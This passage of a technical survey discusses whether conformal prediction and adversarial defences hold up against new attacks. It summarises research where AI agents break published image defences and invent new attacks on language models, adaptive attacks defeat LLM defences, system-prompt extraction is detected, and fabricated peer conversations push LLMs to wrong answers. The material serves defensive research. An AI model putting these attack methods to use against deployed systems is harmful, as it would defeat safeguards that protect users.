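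Recalibration also preserves coverage of old attacks, because they stay on the list, but it enlarges the prediction sets. The model with ordinary ℓ2 training classified only 2.08% of pictures correctly under spatial attacks, so a threshold high enough for those attacks would probably admit most labels. Fine-tuning can make the sets smaller again, but it changes all the scores, so the defender has to recalibrate afterwards. It makes sense to raise the threshold first and retrain while the larger sets are in use. Both repairs require the defender to have the new attack and be able to run it.

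### The damage before repair

Suppose that an attacker alters 5% of inputs and that coverage on these falls from 90% to 20%. Coverage over all inputs is then

0.95 × 90% + 0.05 × 20% = 86.5%

A 3.5-point drop in coverage is easy to overlook, although four out of five people whose inputs are attacked get a prediction set without the true label. To detect the drop, the defender needs labelled inputs from the live system. With 300 of them, 86.5% is about two standard deviations below the target, which is barely enough to raise suspicion. If the attacker alters only 1% of inputs, overall coverage is 89.3%, and the defender needs more than 7,000 labels for the drop to be equally suspicious.

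Adaptive conformal inference would adjust to the 3.5-point shortfall in coverage, but it might not help the people under attack. If the attack is strong enough to keep coverage on altered inputs at 20%, the method can still meet its long-run guarantee of 90% overall coverage by raising coverage on clean inputs to 93.7%.

The number of additional misses before repair is

inputs per day × share attacked × fall in coverage × days until repair

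A system with 10,000 inputs a day would have 10,000 × 0.05 × 0.70 = 350 additional misses per day. Only about 44 of them would occur during three hours of fine-tuning. But if staff label 20 random inputs a day, collecting 300 labels takes 15 days, during which 5,250 additional misses occur. If 1% of inputs are attacked, noticing the problem from these labels would take about a year.

Faster retraining does little good if the defender is slow to notice attacks. Labelling suspicious inputs first, or encouraging users to report errors, could shorten the delay much more than faster retraining would. Attackers can respond by altering fewer inputs and choosing those where a wrong answer benefits them most.

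### How fast new attacks appear

Resilience also depends on how often the defender has to recover. If new attacks appear at random, four times a year on average, and the defender takes ten days to notice and repair each one, the system is exposed to at least one of them about 10% of the time. With 40 new attacks a year and the same ten-day response, it is exposed about two thirds of the time.

AI agents are likely to increase the rate of new attacks. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents could break defences for image classifiers without human help. An agent received the paper and code for a defence and had to write a program that produced successful adversarial images. The benchmark contained 51 implementations from published research and 24 simplified ones from a teaching course. In March 2025, the best agent broke 21% of the published defences.

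The conference version of *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) reports that by July a combination of agents broke 37% of the published defences and 87% of the simplified ones. Combining agents explains some of the increase, but single models had also improved. Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) broke 13% of the published defences, and Claude Opus 4 (2025) broke 30%. Models have become much more capable since then, so these rates are probably well below what agents can now do.

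Attacks on some of the defences had already been published, and the models might have seen them in training. In the March tests, however, giving an agent the paper describing a successful attack did not help it much. The researchers also caution that breaking the benchmark's implementation of a defence does not prove that the best version of that defence would fail.

Agents can now invent better attacks as well as apply known techniques to new defences. In *Claudini* (2026), agents searched for new attack algorithms against language models and found some that outperformed all of the more than 30 existing methods in the comparison. The new algorithms also worked on other models and tasks. These results make it less safe to assume that the strongest published attack is close to the strongest one somebody can find, although they do not concern image classifiers or conformal prediction.

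Defenders can use the same tools. *Claudini* proposes that every new defence should at least withstand this kind of automated search. If an agent finds an attack before deployment, the attack is no longer unknown, and the defender can add it to a calibration list or use it in training. If only the other side finds it, the defender still has to notice the damage before learning from the attack, and faster computers do not make true labels arrive sooner.

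## Can the possible attacks be described in advance?

A defender who could describe every possible attack in advance would not need to wait for labels to detect a new one. The description would have to be broad enough to include unseen attacks but narrow enough to keep the prediction sets small. These requirements conflict, and views on a-priori defence differ mainly on whether any description can meet both.

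### The widest description

If an attacker can replace any input with any other, and coverage is still measured against the original input's label, then a label is guaranteed to be covered only if every prediction set the classifier can return includes it. For example, if the prediction set for even one input omits "cat", the attacker can substitute that input for every cat photograph.

Let K be the set of labels that appear in every prediction set. Coverage under the strongest attacker is the share of inputs whose true label is in K. With ten equally common classes, this share is |K|/10, so 90% coverage requires K to contain at least nine labels. Every prediction set then includes at least nine of the ten labels, even for an unaltered input. With 1,000 equally common classes, the minimum is 900 labels.

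Secret random choices do not help. Let p(y) be the lowest probability, over all inputs, that the set contains label y. An attacker who sends the worst input for each label reduces coverage to the average of the ten values p(y), so 90% coverage requires these values to add up to at least 9. The expected size of the set on any input is at least this sum. A rule that ignores the input and returns all ten labels nine times out of ten has an expected size of 9, so no rule that keeps 90% coverage against this attacker has a smaller expected size.

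Whether such an attacker is realistic depends on what the label describes. In a filter for explicit images, the label describes the picture, so a spammer who sends a landscape instead achieves nothing. In a hospital, the label may describe the patient. If someone swaps a sick patient's scan for a healthy person's, the patient is still sick, but nothing in the new scan can reveal the illness.

Unrestricted inputs are a problem for the filter too. A spammer can keep sending a picture whose prediction set is wrong, so coverage can fall to zero unless the sets are right on every possible picture. Goldwasser and colleagues avoid this by allowing refusals. A defender who can't refuse inputs needs a narrower description of the possible attacks.

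### When perturbation regions overlap

With a narrower description, the same difficulty can arise between two inputs. Suppose a picture z lies in the perturbation regions of both x₁, a photograph of a cat, and x₂, a photograph of a dog. The attacker can turn either photograph into z. The defender sees only z, so its prediction set must include both labels or omit the correct label for at least one of the photographs.

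For norm balls of radius ε, such a z exists whenever x₁ and x₂ are at most 2ε apart, because the midpoint is within ε of each. If they are at most ε apart, x₂ lies in the region around x₁, and even the unaltered dog photograph needs both labels.

The effect depends on how many inputs overlap in this way. Suppose 60% of inputs form pairs with different labels and a shared point. If the defender returned only one label at every shared point, it would miss the correct label for one input in each pair, and coverage would fall by 30 percentage points. A defender with a 90% target can lose at most 10 points, so at least two thirds of the pairs need a set with both labels, even if the model makes no other mistakes.

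Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, note a related condition for ordinary classifiers, which can fit their training data robustly only if no two examples with different labels are too close together. MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, easily meets this condition under the ℓ∞ norm. Its images are almost purely black and white, so two different digits differ in some pixel by nearly 1 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, and balls of radius 0.4 around them do not meet. At radius 0.5 all the balls meet, because a uniformly grey picture is within 0.5 of every picture. A 90% guarantee would then need about nine of the ten digits in the prediction set for the grey picture, although the sets for clean digits could still be small.

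If the label describes what the picture shows, an overlap also proves that the description is wrong. Since z cannot be both simply a cat and simply a dog, at least one of the two changes altered or destroyed the label. A description that allowed only label-preserving changes would never force two labels into a set this way. But a description can still allow changes that alter the label even if it creates no overlaps between the inputs in a data set.

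### Changes that alter the true label

Tramèr and colleagues demonstrated this on MNIST. For a given digit, their program searched the training images for the closest digit of another class, after trying small rotations and shifts. It then moved the original towards that image as far as the limit allowed. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor that enforced the limit. Forty people then labelled a mixture of altered and unaltered digits. An alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on a new label.

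| Limit (ℓ∞) | Success of the program | Success by hand |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

Earlier researchers had proved that one model was at least 87% accurate on the MNIST test set under every change up to 0.4. The model gave the original label to 96% of the program's 100 pictures at that limit, which is consistent with the proof. But it agreed with people's labels on only 63% of those pictures, and on 12% of the pictures altered by hand. The proof is correct, but the region it covers includes pictures of other digits.

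A conformal guarantee would have the same flaw. Suppose a method guarantees 90% coverage of the original label at radius 0.4 and always returns a set containing one label, and that an attacker changes the digit people see in 88% of the pictures. A set can contain the digit people see only if the picture is among the 12% that did not change, or if the set lacks the original label, which is true of at most 10% of sets. Coverage of the digit people see is therefore at most 22%.

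Too wide a description can also do harm during training. In 21 of the program's pictures at a limit of 0.3, people saw a new digit. An ordinary model gave the same answer as people on 33% of these pictures, while a model adversarially trained at that limit did so on none, because it had learned to ignore changes that turn one digit into another. Adding slightly rotated and shifted digits to the training reduced the problem, but models trained for large limits still did worse than an undefended one.

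MNIST is unusually simple and 0.4 is a large change, but later work found similar effects on photographs. *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, a 2023 study, used adversarially trained networks to design changes to images. When the changes had an ℓ2 size of 30, much less than the usual distance between two natural images, about 90% of people's answers no longer matched the original category. Changes designed with ordinary networks had little effect on people. As models get better at resisting meaningless changes, attacks on them increasingly have to change what the picture shows.

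This already happens at 8/255, the usual limit for CIFAR-10. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained a model that classified 73.71% of the 10,000 test images correctly under AutoAttack at that limit. Three members of the team and GPT-4 then labelled the 2,629 attacked images it misclassified. They judged that 727 no longer fitted their original labels. In 39% of these, the model and most of the people gave the same wrong answer, so the attack had apparently produced a recognisable picture of something else.

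The study was small, and the raters also made mistakes on the clean versions, so some of the pictures were hard to begin with. But the attack was aimed at the model rather than at people, and the team checked only the images on which it succeeded. A search aimed at people might find label-changing versions of many more of the 10,000 test images. Even 727 images are 7.3% of the test set, and a conformal method with a 90% target is allowed to miss only 10%. To keep its guarantee for the original labels, the method may have to include labels that no longer match the pictures.

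At 8/255, the norm ball is therefore too wide for some CIFAR-10 images, but also too narrow, because it excludes slight rotations that don't change the label. Changing the radius to correct one of these errors makes the other worse.

### Why "unnoticeable" is not a usable description

A guarantee needs a rule that decides, for any original and altered picture, whether the change counts as an attack, and a bound on the model's scores over all the changes that count. Defenders often describe an attack as a change a person would not notice, which excludes turning a cat into a dog and may include a slight rotation. This description provides neither the rule nor the bound, and whether a change is noticed can also vary with the person, the screen and the viewing time.

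It also leaves out the conspicuous changes that spammers use to get explicit pictures past filters. Goldwasser and colleagues cite 2019 work by Yuan and colleagues, who found seven main types of these changes. The relevant description of these attacks is "changes that leave the picture explicit", which depends on the label.

Tramèr and colleagues prove that a perfect description of that kind would already solve the classification problem. They call a distance aligned with the true labels if every input is closer to all inputs with its own label than to any input with another label. With such a distance and one labelled picture of each class, a defender could classify every new picture correctly by copying the label of the nearest labelled picture. A new cat photograph, for example, would be closer to the labelled cat than to any other labelled picture.

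The theorem rules out an easy way to get a perfect distance, one that ranks all possible pictures correctly, but a defender does not need one. A useful limit on changes only has to preserve the label near inputs that actually occur. It can exclude some harmless changes, as long as it includes the ones attackers use.

One substitute is a learned distance such as LPIPS. Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues (2025) point out in *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* that attackers can also fool the networks behind such distances. An attacker could look for a picture that people find almost identical to the original but that the network places outside the limit, so the guarantee would not cover it.

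Muthukumar and colleagues propose a rule based on labelled examples instead. They call a direction unsafe if moving far enough along it changes the true label. The exact version of their rule measures how far a change goes towards the nearest change of label in every unsafe direction. Any two inputs with different labels are then more than one unit apart, but computing this requires knowing the true label of every possible picture. The practical version uses up to 50 reference pictures from each of the other classes. For a change δ to a picture x, the threat is

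max over reference pictures x̃ of 2⟨δ, x̃ − x⟩ / ‖x̃ − x‖²

where ⟨ , ⟩ is the inner product and negative values count as zero. A threat of 1 means that the change has gone halfway towards some reference picture. Rearranging the formula shows that the threat is at most 1 exactly when the altered picture is at least as close to the original, in ℓ2 distance, as to every reference picture.

In tests on ImageNet, this rule separated most common distortions, such as blur, noise and compression, from changes of label. The ℓ∞ norm could not, because many harmless distortions were as large as changes that replaced the object. But the label-changing examples in this comparison replaced one whole photograph with another, while an attacker can change the label by replacing only the main object. Tramèr and colleagues show a goldfinch replaced by a pineapple with an ℓ2 change of 19.

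The rule would probably allow that replacement. By the formula, any change smaller than half the distance to the nearest reference picture has a threat below 1. If both works use the same brightness scale, the pineapple counts as safe whenever the nearest reference picture is more than 38 away. Full-size photographs of different things usually differ by much more than this. Muthukumar and colleagues can give extra weight to the part of the picture containing the object, which should help, but someone has to mark that part.

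### Describing the effect on the scores instead

A defender could avoid describing pictures altogether and limit only how far an attack shifts the conformal scores. Let δ now be the total variation distance between the true-label scores of clean calibration examples and those of attacked test examples. The true label stays in the set when its score is at most q. This is a single event, and the two distributions cannot disagree about its probability by more than δ. Therefore

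coverage under attack ≥ 1 − α − δ

Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, prove a more general bound that makes no assumption about how the examples depend on each other. Let R be the list of all n + 1 scores, and let Rⁱ be the list after the test example and calibration example i have traded places. For ordinary split conformal prediction, the loss of coverage is at most

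( d(R, R¹) + … + d(R, Rⁿ) ) / (n + 1)

where d is the total variation distance. If trading places makes no difference to the distribution, every term is zero and the usual guarantee returns. With independent examples and an attack on the test input only, each term is at most 2δ − δ². The general theorem then allows nearly twice the loss that the direct argument does when δ is small, but it also covers drifting and dependent data.

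A defender who knew δ could recover the full guarantee by calibrating at 1 − α + δ, but only if δ is smaller than α. Otherwise the attack could push the true label's score to its maximum on more than a share α of inputs, and only sets containing every label would keep the guarantee. With a 90% target, the description of possible attacks must therefore limit the shift to less than 0.1.

The total variation distance δ can also be large when an attack does little harm. Suppose every clean score is an even number of thousandths and an attack adds one thousandth to each. No value occurs in both distributions, so δ is 1, yet hardly any true label's score crosses the threshold. *On a Probability Inequality for Order Statistics* (2026) replaces total variation with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, which compares only the probabilities that a score is at most a given value. This distance is never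 larger than total variation and is often much smaller. In one of the paper's examples, it allows a 90% guarantee where the total variation bound allows none.

A defender cannot use either distance to predict what a future attacker will do, because clean data determine only one of the two distributions. The same calibration set is compatible with an attacker who does nothing (δ = 0) and with one who pushes almost every true-label score close to 1 (δ nearly 1). *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) adds that estimating the total variation distance is impractical without knowing the densities of both distributions. It proposes alternatives that use unlabelled test data, but a defender has no attacked test data until the attack begins.

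Barber and colleagues state that if test inputs bear no resemblance to the training data, no method can guarantee coverage without further assumptions. Their remedy gives more weight to calibration examples that the defender trusts to resemble the test input. If the defender trusts none of them and sets every weight to zero, no coverage is lost, but the prediction set contains every possible answer.

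The weights can help a defender recover from an attack once there are labelled examples of it, so they give no protection on the first day. If each example counts 1% less than the one after it and the attack has stayed the same for the last 300 examples, coverage falls short by at most 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 percentage points.

Testing known attacks does not reveal δ either. The bound can be rearranged as

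δ ≥ 1 − α − coverage under attack

so an observed loss of coverage shows only that δ is at least that large. An attack might move half of all scores from near 0 to 0.6. With a threshold of 0.70, coverage would not change, although δ would be about 0.5, and a slightly stronger version might push all those scores over the threshold.

In Li's experiments on network traffic, the attack through a substitute model hardly affected coverage, so it gave a lower bound on δ close to zero. The querying attack gave lower bounds of 0.075 for LLaMA3-8B and 0.19 for Qwen3-8B. With Li's coverage target of 95%, an allowance for δ could have absorbed at most 0.05, which is less than either value. A stronger attack might raise both lower bounds.

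### Should changes count if nobody can find them?

A description could also be narrower if it left out changes that no attacker could find. Carlevaro and colleagues argue for this, saying that finding the right change is NP-hard. Unless P = NP, no algorithm can solve every case of such a problem in time polynomial in its size. People accept similar reasoning in cryptography, where an attacker with unlimited time could break most encryption by trying every key.

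Cryptography needs a stronger kind of hardness than NP-hardness, which concerns only the worst cases. A cipher has to be hard to break for almost every randomly chosen key. A problem can be NP-hard in general and still be easy for most of the networks and images in use. For example, PGD easily fools undefended classifiers.

The attacker's task is also easier than the one in the theorem, because any picture that pushes the true label past the threshold will do, even if it isn't the most harmful one. A spammer can try 1,000 explicit pictures and use the one that is easiest to disguise. Even a long search may be worthwhile, because once one picture works, the attacker can send copies of it.

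A description based on today's searches will also become outdated when better searches appear, and the defender can't know when that will happen. The hardness of exact verification is less of a problem for defenders, because they can use a cautious bound instead, though the prediction sets will be larger.

For these reasons, changes that nobody can currently find should count, unless someone proves that finding them is hard for the network in use. A convincing proof would show, as proofs in cryptography do, that anyone who could push coverage below the target could also solve a standard problem that experts believe is infeasible. The defender could then guarantee coverage against every attacker with less than a stated amount of computing power, including attackers with new algorithms. Proving only that finding such changes is NP-hard would not support this guarantee.

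### What would settle the question

The best evidence that attacks can be described in advance would be a checkable description for one real task, such as the filter for explicit images. The description would have to be a program that takes an original and an altered picture and outputs whether the change is allowed.

Independent testers would then search the allowed region for pictures that people label differently from the original, as Tramèr and colleagues did on MNIST. If the search failed on 300 randomly chosen originals, they could conclude with 95% confidence that it would succeed on fewer than 1% of all originals. A different search might do better, so the test would need several teams and should include changes made by hand.

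A description could pass this test by allowing almost nothing, so the defender would also have to publish it, wait, and count how many of the spammers' later disguises fall inside it. Yuan and colleagues' seven types suggest that spammers rely on a limited repertoire, but spammers who knew the description would look for an eighth. Finally, the defender would have to compute prediction sets that cover the whole region and show that they remain small on clean pictures.

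For some tasks, the answer can be a definite no. Suppose investigators show that someone with access to a hospital's network can make most sick patients' scans identical to healthy ones. Any accurate description of the attack must then include those changes, so the regions around sick and healthy patients' scans overlap. Even a better algorithm would have to return both labels for many of these scans, so the hospital would have to prevent the tampering.

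## Do results on known attacks predict results on new ones?

Defenders usually predict how a model will handle attacks that nobody has invented yet by holding some known attacks out of training and testing the finished model on them. They may predict the level of performance ("coverage will be about 85%") or only how models will rank ("model A will do better than model B"). Experiments give some support to predictions of rank, but very little to predictions of level.

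### Benchmarks that hold attacks out

*Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) introduced ImageNet-UA, a benchmark of six attacks that defenders are asked not to train on, including elastic warping, simulated fog and snow, and changes to an image's compressed JPEG form. The researchers trained 48 models on 100 of ImageNet's classes. To score a model on an attack, they added up its accuracy at six strengths and expressed the total as a percentage of the total for the best accuracies achieved by training on that attack. A score of 50 means the model is half as accurate as the best models trained on that attack. The table shows models trained on ℓ∞ attacks, with the training limit given in brightness steps out of 255.

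| Training limit | Clean accuracy (%) | Score on ℓ∞ attacks | Mean score on the six held-out attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 86.7 | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| 1 | 86.2 | 46.4 | 30.7 |
| 4 | 83.9 | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| 8 | 79.8 | 82.6 | 42.2 |
| 16 | 74.5 | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| 32 | 70.8 | 88.1 | 31.8 |

Up to a limit of 4, both scores rise. Between 8 and 16, the score on the known attack keeps rising while the score on the held-out attacks falls. A developer who looked only at ℓ∞ attacks would choose the limit of 16, which is worse against the held-out attacks than 4 or 8. Training on ℓ2 attacks did better, with a mean held-out score of up to 50.7. Training on both norms took twice the computation and raised this only to 50.9.

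Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues later revised the paper and replaced the six attacks with eight, including pixelation, wood-grain patterns and coloured polygons. They reported plain accuracy averaged over the eight, which was 1.6% for a standard ResNet-50, 10.0% for the same network trained on ℓ∞ attacks, and 13.9% for one trained on ℓ2 attacks. The best model, DINOv2, reached 27.7%. It had learned from a very large collection of unlabelled images and had no adversarial training.

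Robustness to norm-ball attacks and robustness to unforeseen attacks were correlated overall, but there were large exceptions. One modern network had 0.0% accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks and 19.2% under the unforeseen ones, while the ResNet-50 trained on ℓ∞ attacks had 38.9% and 10.0%. The two networks also differ in size and pre-training, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of adversarial training. But it shows that ranking models by ℓ∞ accuracy can give the wrong order for unforeseen attacks when the models differ in other ways.

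Averaging accuracy over eight attacks also assumes that the attacker picks one at random. DINOv2's accuracy was 14.2% under snow, the attack that lowered it most. A network trained on ℓ∞ attacks averaged 22.3% accuracy but had only 2.5% under the coloured polygons.

*MultiRobustBench* (Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2023) tested 16 defences for CIFAR-10 against nine types of attack at 20 strengths. None of the defences had trained on all the attacks. The benchmark scored a defence's accuracy under each attack as a percentage of the accuracy of a model trained on exactly that attack. The highest average score was 67.76, but the highest worst-case score was 3.30. Dai and colleagues' 2024 position paper repeats the second figure as "3.3% robustness", which overstates the defence's accuracy. If the model trained on that attack classified 60% of images correctly, the defence classified about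 2% correctly, whereas random guessing would get 10%.

Changes to training also affected the average and worst-case scores differently. Adding a million synthetic training images raised the average score and left the worst case about the same. Longer training raised the average but lowered the worst case, apparently because of elastic warping. The defence with the highest average was trained on three norms, while the one with the highest worst-case score combined perceptual training with variation regularisation.

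These scores are several years old, and newer ones are not directly comparable. In December 2025, the MultiRobustBench leaderboard still used the same nine attacks and only the CIFAR-10 dataset. Developers have had years to tune their defences to those attacks, so a high score today would be weaker evidence about new attacks than the same score in 2023. In the 2025 experiments on continual robust training, even models trained on all four attacks stayed below 38% accuracy when the attacker could choose among them.

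*A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025), the largest recent study of how robustness carries over to new attacks on images, covers 1,440 combinations of data set, pre-trained network and training method. All the models were trained on ℓ∞ attacks at 4/255, and the tests added ℓ1 attacks, ℓ2 attacks and 11 ordinary distortions such as blur and snow. Convolutional networks pre-trained on large labelled data sets often did best, ahead of more fashionable designs. Carry-over therefore depends on the network and its pre-training as well as on the attack used in training. But these tests are milder than ImageNet-UA, because the three norm balls overlap and the distortions were not optimised to fool the model.

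### Stronger searches in the same region

A defence can also fail against the kind of change it was built to resist, when someone finds a better way to search for attacks. Most recorded failures are of this type. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examined nine defences accepted at one conference and found that seven relied on distorted gradients. New attacks broke six of those completely and one partly, while staying within the defences' stated limits. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues broke 13 more, although the developers had tried to test them against adaptive attacks. The 13 were chosen as instructive examples, so the result does not estimate how often defences fail.

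The pattern has continued with language models. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 defences, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. Adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

The 63% of published image defences that the AI agents in *AutoAdvExBench* failed to break may still be unsound. Carlini and colleagues note that academics do not usually count breaking a single defence as a research contribution, so a defence may remain unbroken because nobody has seriously tried to break it.

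In all these cases, the original results failed to predict what a better search would find, even inside the declared region, because they measured how good the first search was. A proof avoids this problem, but only inside the region.

The smallest change to a known attack is a larger limit on its strength, and even this can greatly weaken a defense. Hou and Liu trained a CIFAR-10 model on attacks of strength 1/255. It classified 86.80% of images correctly at that strength but only 20.50% at 8/255, less than half the accuracy of a model trained at 8/255. Qian and Xing showed that conformal calibration at a single strength has the same weakness.

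### Separating a weak search from a new kind of attack

When a defence fails on a held-out attack, it is often unclear whether the attack is a new kind or just a better search. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (Zaro, 2026) separated the two for detectors of malicious network traffic. Zaro had planned to use altered versions of known attacks as a stand-in for new ones, and included some truly unseen attacks only to check that the stand-in was realistic. The mismatch between the two became the subject of the paper.

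The data contained six families of attack, such as port scans and password guessing. Zaro trained four detectors and set each threshold so that about 1% of harmless traffic would raise an alarm, much as conformal calibration does. In the first test, an attacker altered known attacks by changing up to 42 of 82 features within a fixed limit. In the second, Zaro left one family out of training and tested on it, repeating this for all six. The table shows the percentage of attacks detected.

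| Detector | Known attacks, altered (strongest attack tried) | Unseen families (average of six) |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 99.7 | 76.2 |
| XGBoost | 99.7 | 40.2 |
| Convolutional network | 90.9 | 25.8 |
| Transformer | 94.6 | 22.8 |

The first two detectors combine many decision trees, so an exact search is possible. For each sampled attack, a solver either found an alteration that evaded the detector or proved that none existed within the limit. It proved that at least 99.8% of the attacks could not evade the random forest, and practically none could evade XGBoost. The detectors therefore failed on the unseen traffic, 60% of which XGBoost missed, because the new attack families differed from the known ones, not because the search had overlooked alterations within the limit.

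The results on altered attacks correctly predicted that the tree-based detectors would do better than the neural networks on unseen families. But XGBoost had the same score as the random forest on altered attacks and only about half its detection rate on unseen families. The two neural networks also ranked in opposite orders on the two tests. On a second data set, the gap between the two tests was 16.5 points for the random forest, 28.1 for XGBoost and 67.9 for the convolutional network.

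This test is harder than most of those for images. A photograph of a cat behind artificial fog still shows a cat, but a port scan is not an altered version of a password-guessing attack, so the test is closer to checking whether a classifier recognises a class it has never seen. Still, developers present altered known attacks as substitutes for new ones, and Zaro's results show how misleading that can be.

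Detectors seem to do much better on a new attack family when it resembles one they were trained on. Every detector caught 100% of distributed denial-of-service attacks when that family was held out of training, probably because the training data still included ordinary denial-of-service attacks. Results also varied with the sample of data used. In five runs on different samples, the random forest caught more than 80% of unseen port scans twice and less than 26% the other three times.

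### Results in favour of carry-over

Some recent held-out tests have gone much better. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) evaluated a detector for attempts to extract a language model's hidden instructions. It held out each of four attack families in turn, and the detector caught an average of 99.98% of the unseen attacks with no false alarms, a stronger result than any in Zaro's study. But the four families already existed and shared a goal, and attackers could still design a fifth to evade this detector.

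*REPLICANT* (2026) reports that malware detectors trained against one attacker also resisted another. Both attackers had full access to the model, but the training attacker learned a general strategy, while the unseen one searched separately for each file. *REPLICANT* attributes the result to the variety of examples the training attacker produced while it was learning. This supports the idea that robustness carries over between search methods, but it is weaker evidence that robustness carries over to new kinds of changes to files.

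*PP3D* (2025), a detector of deceptive web pages, caught at least 99% of the pages from each of ten held-out campaigns, at a false alarm rate of 1%. However, the training data could still include other campaigns of the same category. A fake software page with a different design is not a very new attack for a detector trained on many other fake software pages. The result suggests that the detector can catch new campaigns in familiar categories, but it doesn't predict how well the detector would work on a new category.

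These results suggest that robustness carries over to new attacks that resemble those used in training, but often not to others. To predict whether a defense will work, a defender would need to know how similar the next attack will be, which again requires describing attacks that do not exist yet.

### Wrong answers from other models

Hardly any of these studies measured conformal coverage. Hu and Su (September 2026) did in *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction*, using a kind of attack that no norm ball describes. They gave multiple-choice questions to four open language models with seven to nine billion parameters and calibrated prediction sets on the answers each model gave alone. At test time, the models also saw a made-up conversation in which other models all gave the same wrong answer.

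Coverage fell from 90.0% to 73.9%. The question had not changed, so its distance from the original was zero under any norm, but the probability of the correct answer often dropped sharply. When the invented colleagues disagreed with each other or all gave the correct answer, coverage rose slightly above the target.

Hu and Su combined the four models into one predictor and considered an attacker who does not know the correct answers but attacks the 10% of questions on which the system reports the least confidence. Coverage on those questions fell from 92.2% to 51.9%, while coverage over all questions fell only from 90.1% to 86.0%.

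A natural fix is to compute a separate threshold for each model, again from its answers alone. With a 90% target, coverage under attack was still only about 61% for Qwen2.5-7B, 72% for Llama-3.1-8B and 74% for Mistral-7B. Only Gemma-2-9B stayed at 90%. Separate thresholds worked much better with a 95% target, with coverage rising to about 90% for Qwen and 88% for Mistral. Weighting the calibration examples to resemble the test questions makes no difference, because both sets of questions come from the same distribution, so all the weights are equal.

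Calibrating on answers given under the same pressure restored 90% coverage for the combined predictor, but it raised the average prediction set size from 2.4 to 3.1 of the four options. Carlevaro and colleagues would recommend this repair, which requires the defender to know the attack.

Li's idea of scoring only what the attacker cannot reach would also work here. If the defender computes the prediction set from the answer the model gives before receiving any messages, the messages cannot change the set, but the defender loses the benefit of correct answers from others. A defender also has to recognise that messages can carry an attack before choosing either repair, and one who had tested only altered questions would have had no reason to consider messages.

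Hu and Su also measured how often each model switched to the wrong answer under pressure on one type of task, then used those rates to predict how the models would rank on coverage under pressure on another type. The predicted ranking was in the right direction for 35 of 42 pairs of task types. The models' accuracy and confidence when working alone were poor predictors. A stress test with one attack can therefore help a defender choose a model for new tasks under the same attack, but the study did not test whether the ranking would hold under a different attack.

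### What a held-out test can prove

Suppose that a defence has faced nine families of attack that played no part in its design, and that D₁ to D₉ are the losses of coverage they caused. A tenth family then appears and causes a loss D₁₀. If the ten families are exchangeable, each is equally likely to be the most harmful, so

P( D₁₀ ≤ max(D₁, …, D₉) ) ≥ 9/10

This is the conformal argument from ranks, with attack families in place of calibration examples. With k families, the probability is at least k/(k + 1), so a defender needs 19 families for 95% confidence and 99 families for 99%. More images per family make each loss estimate more precise but do not raise this probability.

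The defence also has to treat all ten attack families alike. If the developer trained it on the nine known families, its losses on them will be too low to predict its loss on the tenth, which is also why a defender should not calibrate on training data.

Even under these assumptions, the bound may be of little use, because it guarantees only that the defence will be at least as accurate on the new family as on the known family it handles worst. For the best defence in Dai and colleagues' 2023 benchmark, that guaranteed accuracy would be close to zero. The bound is useful only if the defence does well on every held-out family.

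The larger problem is that attackers choose. Suppose an attacker tries m new families and uses the most harmful one. If all 9 + m families are exchangeable, and there are no ties, the chance that the attacker's choice is no worse than the worst of the nine is

9 / (9 + m)

The chance is 90% if the attacker tries one family, 50% if the attacker tries nine and 10% if the attacker tries 81. To keep it at 90%, the defender would have to test nine times as many families as the attacker tries, without knowing how many the attacker will try.

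An attacker who knows that a filter resists blur, noise and rotation will look for a different kind of attack instead of trying families at random. The new family then comes from a different process than the nine, so the families are no longer exchangeable and even the formula with m does not apply. Hu and Su make a similar point about weighting. If an attacker can change the messages after seeing the defender's estimate, there is no fixed test distribution to estimate.

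One held-out attack family that breaks coverage is enough to disprove the claim that a defence withstands every new attack, but success on any number of families supports only a claim about families that arise in the same way as those tested.

### A fair test

A test of carry-over for conformal prediction should meet five conditions.

1. The developer fixes the model, the threshold and the promised coverage before a separate team chooses the held-out families.

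2. The team holds out whole families. If elastic warping is in the test, the developer may not train on other ways of shifting pixels, and a new campaign or a neighbouring norm does not count as a new family.

3. For each family, attackers with full knowledge of the defence search for the most harmful change, and people check that the altered pictures still fit their labels. Where an exact search or a proven bound is possible, the team uses it, so that nobody mistakes a weak attack for carry-over.

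4. The team reports coverage and set size for clean inputs, for each family separately, and for an attacker who picks the worst family for each input.

5. The developer repeats the training several times with different random samples. A single run of Zaro's random forest could have suggested either 25% or 85% detection of unseen port scans.

Hu and Su's experiments show why the team has to report set size. With a different conformal score, pressure from other models barely reduced coverage on the low-confidence questions, but only because the sets contained nearly all four options. Sets that are large only on attacked inputs are less of a problem, since they at least warn the user.

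With a target of 90% and 1,000 test images per family, measured coverage varies by about one percentage point by chance. Results on known attacks would appear to carry over to new ones if coverage stayed above roughly 87% on all of, say, 19 held-out families, and if the prediction sets for clean images were not much larger than those of ordinary conformal prediction. The evidence would be stronger if coverage held up as attackers were given more time and freedom to invent families. It would count against carry-over if coverage were on target for known attacks but far below target for even one new family, particularly if a proof or an exact search had ruled out a better attack of the known kind.

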